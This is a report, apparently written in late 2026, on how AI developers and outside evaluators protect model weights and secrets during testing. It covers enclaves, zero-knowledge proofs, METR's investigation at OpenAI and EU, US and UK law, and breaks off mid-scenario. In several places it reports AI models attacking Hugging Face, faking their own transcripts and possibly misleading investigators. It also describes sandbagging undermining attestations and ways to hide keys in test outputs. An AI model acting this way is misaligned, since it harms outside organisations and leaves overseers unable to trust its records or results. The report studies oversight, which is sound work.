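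Side channels are a subtler problem. They are physical traces of a calculation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses, that sometimes let an outsider work out secret data. A language model produces its tokens in a regular sequence, so its traces may be unusually easy to follow. *When Agents Handle Secrets* found no systematic study of how much these traces reveal when a language model runs in an enclave.

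None of these attacks targeted a real AI evaluation, and most require more access than an ordinary tester has. But a state that wanted a frontier model could afford a $1,000 device and the people to install it. For now, an enclave looks worthwhile as extra protection on a machine the developer already guards, but not sufficient reason to send the weights to someone else's facility.

### How much a score can reveal

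A perfect enclave would still let out the result, so the two sides have to decide how detailed the result should be. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values. The most information it can carry is

log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Full transcripts of two billion tokens take up about 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, which is nearly 10 billion times as much.

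An evaluator usually wants more than one number. A list showing which of the 2,000 questions the model got right carries at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is too small to hold a useful amount of the weights or a worked protocol, but it shows which topics the model knows. Lists like this seem a good default for any test that a program can mark.

Small results are safe only if the program that produces them isn't malicious. The weights arrive at the machine as an encrypted file, typically with a 256-bit key. A malicious test program that could read the key could hide it in 39 scores or in a single list of 2,000 marks. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could then decrypt the whole model. The developer therefore has to check the program even if its output is tiny, and prevent it from reading the key. Schnabl and colleagues run the test code in a sandbox inside the enclave, separate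 from the software that manages the enclave.

### Tests that need more than a score

Many tests for dangerous abilities need an expert to read the answers. A biologist might have to judge whether a protocol would work, or notice that the model made one mistake and got everything else right. In Google's trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them by hand. The enclave hid the weights, but the testers still saw the outputs, so the risks of misuse and distillation were the same as in any black-box test.

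The enclave could instead release a random sample. If it ran 100,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each and released 50, the biologist would get about 4 megabytes of text instead of 8 gigabytes. That would be a poor training set for a rival's model. Sampling would do less to prevent misuse, because a malicious reader may need only one good protocol.

Another option, proposed in the forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, is to have an open-weight language model mark the answers inside the enclave, so that no person sees them. The model would read both sides' secrets and release only the agreed findings. Each side could practise on an identical copy beforehand, so a developer might find a style of answer that reliably fools it. The evaluator would also have to trust an AI's judgement on questions where it wanted an expert's.

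Investigators who can't specify every analysis in advance might use a system like the one in *INTCC* (2026), which lets a person work interactively from outside the enclave. The sensitive data stays inside, and results come out only through approved functions. The developer would still have to limit how much the combined results revealed.

Hacking tests also fit badly in an enclave, which should have few or no ways to send data out. The whole simulated network would have to run inside the enclave or behind a tightly controlled connection. That would be inconvenient, but if both sides had checked the network settings as part of the attested software, they might have noticed before a test that internet access was on. Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own sandbox, because the fingerprint would no longer match. This seems optimistic, since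 they describe the chip taking fingerprints as the software loads, before the tampering would happen.

### Proving a result without an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI test, the statement might be that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 62 on a certain set of 500 questions. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues worked out how to prove test results this way. The developer first publishes the fingerprint, called a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the questions and publishes the score with a proof. The evaluator checks the proof using public software and never handles the weights.

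This is practical for the evaluator because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*, and that each table has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, small multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

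*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only about 200 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the checker picks the random numbers from a large enough range. Proof systems for AI models combine related checks with commitments that let the checker test the numbers without seeing them.

The person making the proof has much more work to do, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation. Schnabl and colleagues describe South's approach as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues' zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT cut the time for GPT-2 to less than 25 seconds.

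Proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take about five days at 15 minutes each. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large as the one zkLLM handled. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, a single proof would take about 19 hours, and answers with long reasoning would take longer.

The evaluator could save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would first commit to all the model's answers, and the evaluator would then pick 100 at random for the developer to prove. To shift a percentage score by five points, the developer would have to falsify at least 5 per cent of the answers. If it falsified 5 per cent, the chance that the sample included none of the false answers would be about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Proving 100 answers from a 13-billion-weight model would take about a day.

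Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to training as well. In their 2024 system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data contained a particular copyrighted image, and get an answer with a proof. Such proofs would be useful to an auditor of a frontier model, because training records are among the most sensitive things a developer can show. But the team demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier models.

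These proofs hide the model from the tester, but the developer still has to see the test questions to run them. The commitment stops the developer from swapping in a model trained on those questions. The developer could still train its next model on them, so the tester can safely use them only once.

### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would hide the questions too. The evaluator encrypts a question, the developer runs the model on the encrypted version without decrypting it, and the evaluator decrypts the answer. A toy code, for example, could write each number as a power of two, so that 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. Somebody who multiplies 8 by 16 gets 128, the code for 7, and has added 3 and 4 without decoding either. Real schemes use codes that nobody can read without the key, and they allow both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate a neural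 network.

In a related method, secure multi-party computation, several computers calculate together, each holding a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own. PUMA, a 2023 system of this kind, took about five minutes per token to run a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 20,000-token answer would have taken about 69 days. Researchers have since built faster systems, but PUMA was far slower than an enclave.

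With encryption alone, the evaluator also can't verify which model the developer used. The developer could run a weaker model on the encrypted questions and return its answers instead. To rule this out, the evaluator would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the developer ran the right model, which takes more computation. And because the evaluator reads the answers in full, this method doesn't prevent distillation or misuse.

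### What a valid result leaves open

An attestation or a proof can show that a program ran correctly on certain weights, but not that the program was a good test. The questions might have been too easy, or the tester might not have known how to get the best out of the model. The attestation or proof would still be valid if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In principle, an enclave could first train the model to try to expose sandbagging, but the two sides would have to plan for that in advance.

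The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also run its public service inside enclaves. Each reply would come with an attestation linking it to the model's fingerprint and test results, so customers could check that they were talking to the audited model. A company might accept the slowdown of 5 to 7 per cent, but it would have to run every customer's request on suitable hardware.

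Even a harmless update to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so a company that updates its model every week would need a new test every week or a rule for which updates don't need one. A change to the model's standing instructions or safety filters could make it much more dangerous without changing the fingerprint of the weights, and would go undetected unless the attestation covered those as well. Schnabl and colleagues' system can also certify that a compressed model came from a particular larger one, but their results show that the two may perform differently. And a company could keep its most dangerous model for its own staff, who would have no reason to ask for an attestation.

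## How do today's evaluators protect what they see?

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs are still rare in real evaluations. Most evaluators protect a company's secrets by working on its premises or through its servers, signing a confidentiality agreement and letting the company cut sensitive details from their reports. The contracts are usually confidential too, so the public knows little about how evaluators vet their staff or store transcripts. However, METR published the terms of its summer 2026 investigation at OpenAI in unusual detail.

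### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed three outsiders to study how the models had behaved. METR sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the models had received and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh and also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had to leave aside whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the models had got into OpenAI's own systems and whether its planned fixes were any good.

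The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI said it had encrypted that model after the incident and shut out its own researchers too. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems either, so they had to ask for data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message board the models had used to coordinate the attack. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

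Analysing this material on site kept a valuable collection of text inside the company. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens each, together they would contain nearly four billion tokens of unedited reasoning, most of it from an unreleased model. That is about twice as much as the two-billion-token evaluation in the earlier example, and a rival could have learned a lot by training on it.

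Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol's hacking filters interfered at first, so OpenAI turned them off and also supplied what METR calls a "rail-free" version. Studying one dangerous model therefore required a less restricted copy of another. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but using it would have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to the competitor.

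OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 snippets of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets so readers could tell them from quotations. It left one snippet out because it wasn't sure enough of the meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

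The limit of 30 was almost certainly not meant to prevent distillation, because a hundred snippets of 50 words each come to only 5,000 words, far too little to train a model on. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason, and an expert might learn something about the company's training methods from a few lines of raw reasoning. But this is a much weaker reason than the one for keeping the full transcripts on site.

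METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits seem a minor threat to its independence because they only covered the cost of the analysis.

### How the visit compares with recommended controls

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven of the risks in their RUSI study. METR's visit is a useful test of how some of them work in practice:

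| Risk | Some recommended controls | METR's visit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; session logs; staff screening | No access to the main model or directly to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Capability reconstruction | Need-to-know approval; a ban on collecting data in a way that would allow distillation | OpenAI supplied the data on request and cut training details from the report |
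| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the purpose of the test; a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities | Investigators used versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically; end dates in the contract | Three short visits |

The ban on collecting data for distillation is the hardest of these to apply. An evaluator has to keep transcripts to support its findings, and a good archive of transcripts is also a good training set. A contract can forbid the evaluator from training on them, but it doesn't bind someone who steals the archive. Hurel and colleagues therefore also want evaluators to have policies on storing, sending and retaining transcripts. Deleting transcripts early would reduce the risk of theft, but nobody could check the evaluator's work later. Both problems become smaller if the developer keeps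 the archive and the evaluator returns to consult it, provided the developer can't alter the files.

Hurel and colleagues also assign responsibility for each of the 21 sets of controls. The developer alone is responsible for eight, and the developer and evaluator share the other 13, so the evaluator is never solely responsible. This makes sense for technical measures, since the developer usually runs the model, but less so for transcripts on the evaluator's own computers, which the developer can't see. The recommendation that evaluators be required to pass a security assessment before they get access would help with that. A small non-profit might struggle to pay for an assessment, but several developers could accept the same one.

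In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access. They described access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, through an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. It mostly covers what a developer owes its evaluators, whereas the RUSI controls mostly protect the developer. A contract needs both, because restrictions that stop a reviewer from leaking anything may also stop them from finding anything out.

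The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is more cautious. It describes what its members do and says that their aims and methods differ. Its report also shows that different kinds of review expose different secrets. An outsider who repeats a company's tests may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum warns that perfect repetition may be impossible if the tests depend on company secrets or on equipment that the company can't share securely. An outsider who reviews only the design of the tests needs documents but no access to the model.

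In what the Forum calls a holistic review, an outside reviewer checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion that a model is safe. The reviewer needs to see risk analyses and decision thresholds, which would do little to help a rival build a model. This material can still be sensitive, because detailed documents about safeguards could help someone bypass those safeguards.

### Tests on the evaluator's own systems

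Irregular and Britain's AISI do most of their model testing in simulated networks that they build and run. The developer keeps the weights, but the evaluator holds the transcripts and login details, so the developer depends on the evaluator to notice and report problems.

AISI took too long to report its incident in July 2026. It discovered what the models were doing on 28 July but, according to OpenAI, didn't tell the company until 3 August. Nothing suggests that the delay did any harm. But a thief with a stolen login to an unreleased model could have collected a lot of text in six days, and the developer could have cancelled the login within minutes of being told. A contract could require evaluators to notify the developer within 24 hours of discovering an incident, even if they don't yet know what happened.

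Apollo Research is still asking for white-box access, so its tests presumably rely mostly on a model's answers. It therefore has fewer secrets to protect than an embedded team would, though it may still hold transcripts from unreleased models.

Government institutes don't depend on companies for money, and they can vet staff more thoroughly than a private group can. Anyone who tests a model in a classified setting needs a security clearance. But secrets can spread within a government, for instance through the informal reports to the White House that PBS News described. A company has no practical way to track which offices receive the information it disclosed.

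The public knows less about the government's arrangements than about METR's. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Releasing the general rules for access seems unlikely to help anyone copy a model, though there may be good reasons to keep test results secret.

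### What changed after the summer's incidents

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks. The review would cover how to identify the riskiest evaluations and when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating tests, handling credentials, and monitoring and stopping runs. OpenAI said it would set up clearer ways to report incidents and bring together government institutes, evaluators and other AI companies to discuss shared practices.

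Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment. It also began work on a white paper about containing models during hacking tests, and OpenAI planned to take part.

These plans are mainly meant to keep a model inside its test. Better handling of credentials and faster reporting would also make leaks less likely, but an employee can copy transcripts even from a perfectly sealed network. Reviewers concerned about leaks would have to ask different questions, such as who can open the transcripts, whether anyone checks how much they download, and when the files are deleted.

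In September, Britain's institute seemed to be losing access to new models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. If OpenAI did hold anything back, it didn't do so for long, because on 1 December the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off.

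Private evaluators were getting deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to let outside groups test its models during training. A tester with that access may learn how a model's abilities changed during training, which is closer to the training recipe than anything in a finished model's answers.

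### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period, with access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

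Anthropic's reason for embedding evaluators is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator can read this material and publish a conclusion about it. The aim is for the evaluator to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does.

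Embedding evaluators also removes one of the best protections against leaks, which is that outsiders normally have too little time and access to copy much. An evaluator with employee-like access for months would have much the same opportunity Linwei Ding had at Google. They would be hard to distinguish from ordinary staff in the company's logs, because their job is to read sensitive documents from many teams.

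Embedding evaluators can still be reasonable, because six extra people add little to the risk from a company's own workforce, and the company can watch them more closely than everyone else. But the developer should no longer assume that an evaluator knows too little to pass on a training recipe. The usual confidentiality agreement for a short test isn't designed for someone who has attended meetings for half a year.

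Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed remedies included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Company observers would make it harder for evaluators to copy files, but they would also learn what the evaluators were looking for. An engineer with doubts about a safety decision might not mention those doubts in front of a colleague. If the company instead logged the evaluators' computer use and let them interview staff privately, it could get most of the protection without discouraging engineers from speaking.

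The ban on working at two companies would be expensive if it applied to individuals, and possibly unworkable if it applied to whole organisations. An organisation with teams of six would need 24 people to cover four companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies and used confidential material, which would have been impossible if each company had demanded that METR work only for it. A ban on simultaneous work also wouldn't stop someone from moving straight from one company to its rival. A cooling-off period of several months would protect companies better, because training methods go out of date, but the organisation would have to pay people who could not do their most valuable work in the meantime.

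Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless pays Accenture, and that it has acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection from pressure. But a large consulting firm has many other clients who would like to know how a leading AI company works, so it needs strict barriers between its evaluators and its other consultants.

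### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately been asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Stan's summary of the Reuters report says that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and sign off new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want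 to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

Neither answer flatly denies the story, and Anthropic's confirms part of it. A week after the reported shift, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero, Anthropic can't veto them. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. The terms on offer therefore seem to range from requiring company approval of a whole report to giving the evaluator almost complete freedom.

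The right to remove particular secrets from an evaluator's report is enough for a company to prevent a capability leak. With the right to approve the whole report, the company could also block an embarrassing conclusion, such as a finding that its monitoring misses a lot of bad behaviour. That finding would damage the company, but no rival could use it to build a model. If the details might help an attacker, the evaluator can wait to publish until the company has fixed the problem, as security researchers do.

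In practice, secrets and conclusions are harder to separate. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the training details that OpenAI cut from METR's report might have been useful to a competitor, but they might also have helped readers work out why the model attacked Hugging Face and whether other models are likely to do the same.

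### Does secrecy make a review less independent?

Readers can't fully check a report if the company under review has removed some of the evidence. The evaluator may also soften its language to keep its access. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI's comments on the drafts also covered emphasis and tone. METR says it stands by its conclusions regardless.

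METR addresses redaction mainly through a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is better than a promise to mention large cuts, because removing a single number could ruin the argument, while a company could remove ten pages about its computer hardware without affecting it.

But a redaction statement covers only what the evaluator saw, and in this case the choice of data mattered more than the redactions. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had 285, which OpenAI later estimated contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR warned that it might be missing important events and asked for a broader set. OpenAI at first preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take time. It then invited METR back for a third visit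 and supplied over 1,000 more transcripts.

METR learned only after OpenAI provided extra data that some models had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, which became one of its main findings. If METR had published after the second visit, its report would have missed this, even though it could have truthfully said that OpenAI had removed nothing important. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data, but it didn't have to. Evaluators should therefore publish how the company selected the evidence, what they asked for and what they didn't get, as METR did. This would rarely reveal anything about how to build a model.

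Evaluators can also put sensitive evidence in a confidential annex for the company or a regulator and publish the conclusion. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was similar in that it relied on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's access to confidential material did not keep it from calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

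Readers still have to take METR's word for what the examples show, so its reputation matters. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about disasters caused by AI. Readers who distrust METR for that reason, or because they think it is too friendly with AI companies, won't be reassured by its account of evidence they can't see.

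Embedded staff solve part of the problem because they can look for evidence themselves and rely less on what the company selects. But they can't prove to the public that they looked in the right places, and after months in the same office they may start to see things as the company does. A second evaluator could read the same confidential evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first one's conclusion. This would be most convincing if the two had different funders and political critics. But it would also double the number of outsiders who know the secrets, so it seems best to reserve it for the few findings on which a release decision depends.

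## What does the law require of those who are given access?

A company that has to admit an inspector may not get to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. European Union law partly makes up for this, because officials can demand access to a model's weights but the people who use that access must keep what they learn secret. American and British law mostly punishes people who steal or disclose secrets. None of these legal systems sets a specific security standard for private evaluators, and most evaluators can leave to work for a rival developer.

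### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and its online guide to the Act describes two main powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, along with anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models. It can get access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

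The code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network can do, so "source code" is an odd thing to single out. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, is more specific. The Commission can now ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have.

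The access has to fit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a model refuses to give weapons advice, it would have trouble justifying a request for the weights. Access to the weights could mean examining them on the developer's servers or receiving a copy. The regulation leaves that choice to each decision, though it affects the risk of a leak more than almost anything else in the rules.

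The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer that can watch a test can learn the questions. But Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs as one of the controls against model theft, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own. A sealed log that the developer could open only if it suspected a leak would protect both sides.

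### What the Commission's experts must protect

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidentiality of the information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information, including developers' documents, with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

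The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Under its 2026 regulation, it must first consider whether an expert has information security protocols, and the expert must maintain "appropriate" ones throughout the appointment. The cybersecurity and deletion duties in Article 78 also apply to experts, as does the EU treaties' rule of professional secrecy, which continues after the work ends. But the regulation doesn't specify any certification, vetting procedure or minimum level of protection. A professor using an ordinary university laptop might qualify if the Commission considered the laptop's security appropriate for the job.

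The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and what contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. This is probably unavoidable, because most people with experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the companies that make them.

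A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. A developer with a reasonable suspicion but no proof may have to give the expert access. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

Some experts may come from the Act's scientific panel, whose 60 members appear on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they serve renewable two-year terms, during which they can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule covers members' own contracts and doesn't mention those of their employers. For example, Miles Brundage is a member, and his institute, AVERI, took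 part in Google's double-blind test. Members must declare such interests publicly, so developers can at least see them.

The panel has stricter rules for handling developers' information. If it wants data from a developer, at least a third of its members must support the request. The AI Office then shows the data only to the members working on that task, normally one lead author and two contributors. They must first explain how they will keep it safe, and the AI Office can refuse if it foresees a security problem. Letting three people out of 60 see the data is a sensible way to apply need-to-know, and the Commission could do the same for its evaluations.

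### What the Code of Practice leaves open

The Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The people who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the Act's obligations for the riskiest models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate those models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

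To qualify, an evaluator must have appropriate security protocols and agree to protect confidential business information. The Code doesn't define "appropriate", and it leaves the company and the evaluator to settle how long to keep transcripts, how quickly to report a leak and where the evaluator's staff may work next.

This vagueness can also hurt evaluators. A company that didn't want outside testing could set security requirements that no small non-profit could afford to meet, then claim the exemption because it had found nobody qualified. A common security standard would protect the company's secrets and make that excuse harder to use.

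It is also unclear how far Article 78 covers an evaluator that a company hires under the Code. The evaluator is arguably a "person involved in the application" of the Act and would therefore have a duty of confidentiality. But the specific duties to secure and delete data apply to authorities and the Commission's own experts, so a private evaluator's obligations come mainly from its contract.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

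The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported later that month that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

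OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models attacked outside organisations. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. It had therefore made no formal finding against either company, and apparently hadn't used its power to test their models in response to the incidents.

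The two cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption's scope will also matter for evaluators, who often get helpful-only versions and unfinished checkpoints before release. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the market before it can demand access, and the Act's confidentiality rules may not protect what outsiders see before then.

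### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report, for each new frontier model, how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by reporting that. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must give their reasons and keep the unredacted version for five years.

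SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow and that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the duty. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole a complete copy of a frontier model from an evaluator and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under SB 53.

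New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in many respects, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Neither law sets security requirements for evaluators.

Outside testing is still voluntary at the federal level, including under the executive order of June 2026. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. If Congress requires audits, many more people will see developers' secrets, so the law should also state how auditors must protect those secrets.

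| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on outside review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission can compel access, and its experts have a duty of secrecy |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories use outside evaluators, with two exemptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
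| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for companies | The government can ask to see models early |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | None unless Congress passes it |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | None unless Congress passes it |

Staff at the American testing centre are legally required to keep secrets. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request documents.

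US security rules could conflict with European inspections. *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was a trusted partner. If the US government barred a company from showing a model to foreigners while the European Commission was demanding access to it, the company would have to disobey one of them.

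### Britain's institute

Britain's AISI gets access only because companies agree to provide it, and they can withdraw it. The people who drafted the European code's safety chapter admired AISI's ability to recruit but remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and this duty continues after they leave. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures a crime, but it mainly concerns matters such as defence, intelligence and international relations. The Act might cover a report on a model's ability to attack military networks, but it probably wouldn't cover a developer's training recipe, even though the recipe could be worth more to a competitor.

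Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who knowingly passes a trade secret to a foreign power without permission can go to prison for up to 14 years, whether they work for AISI or a private evaluator. This offence wouldn't apply to a tester who gave the same information to an ordinary commercial rival.

### Who pays for a leak

The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide the models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access. The implementing rules set no fine for an expert who was given access and lost the developer's weights. The Commission could end the expert's appointment, and the developer could sue under national law.

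Fining evaluators on the same scale would achieve little, because a non-profit with a budget of €10 million can't pay €600 million. A lawsuit for damages has the same problem, and payment wouldn't undo the copying of a file. Checking an evaluator's security before granting access makes more sense than relying on penalties afterwards.

Criminal law is a stronger deterrent for individuals. In the United States, stealing a trade secret can carry up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, under these laws. But these laws apply to people who act knowingly. Carelessness, such as a tester leaving transcripts in badly configured cloud storage, is usually handled under the contract.

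### An evaluator who joins a rival

Suppose a tester works for a private evaluator in California and spends six months inside Developer A with access similar to an employee's. She learns that a new way of grading practice problems improved the model and that three other approaches failed. She then accepts a job at Developer B, taking no files with her.

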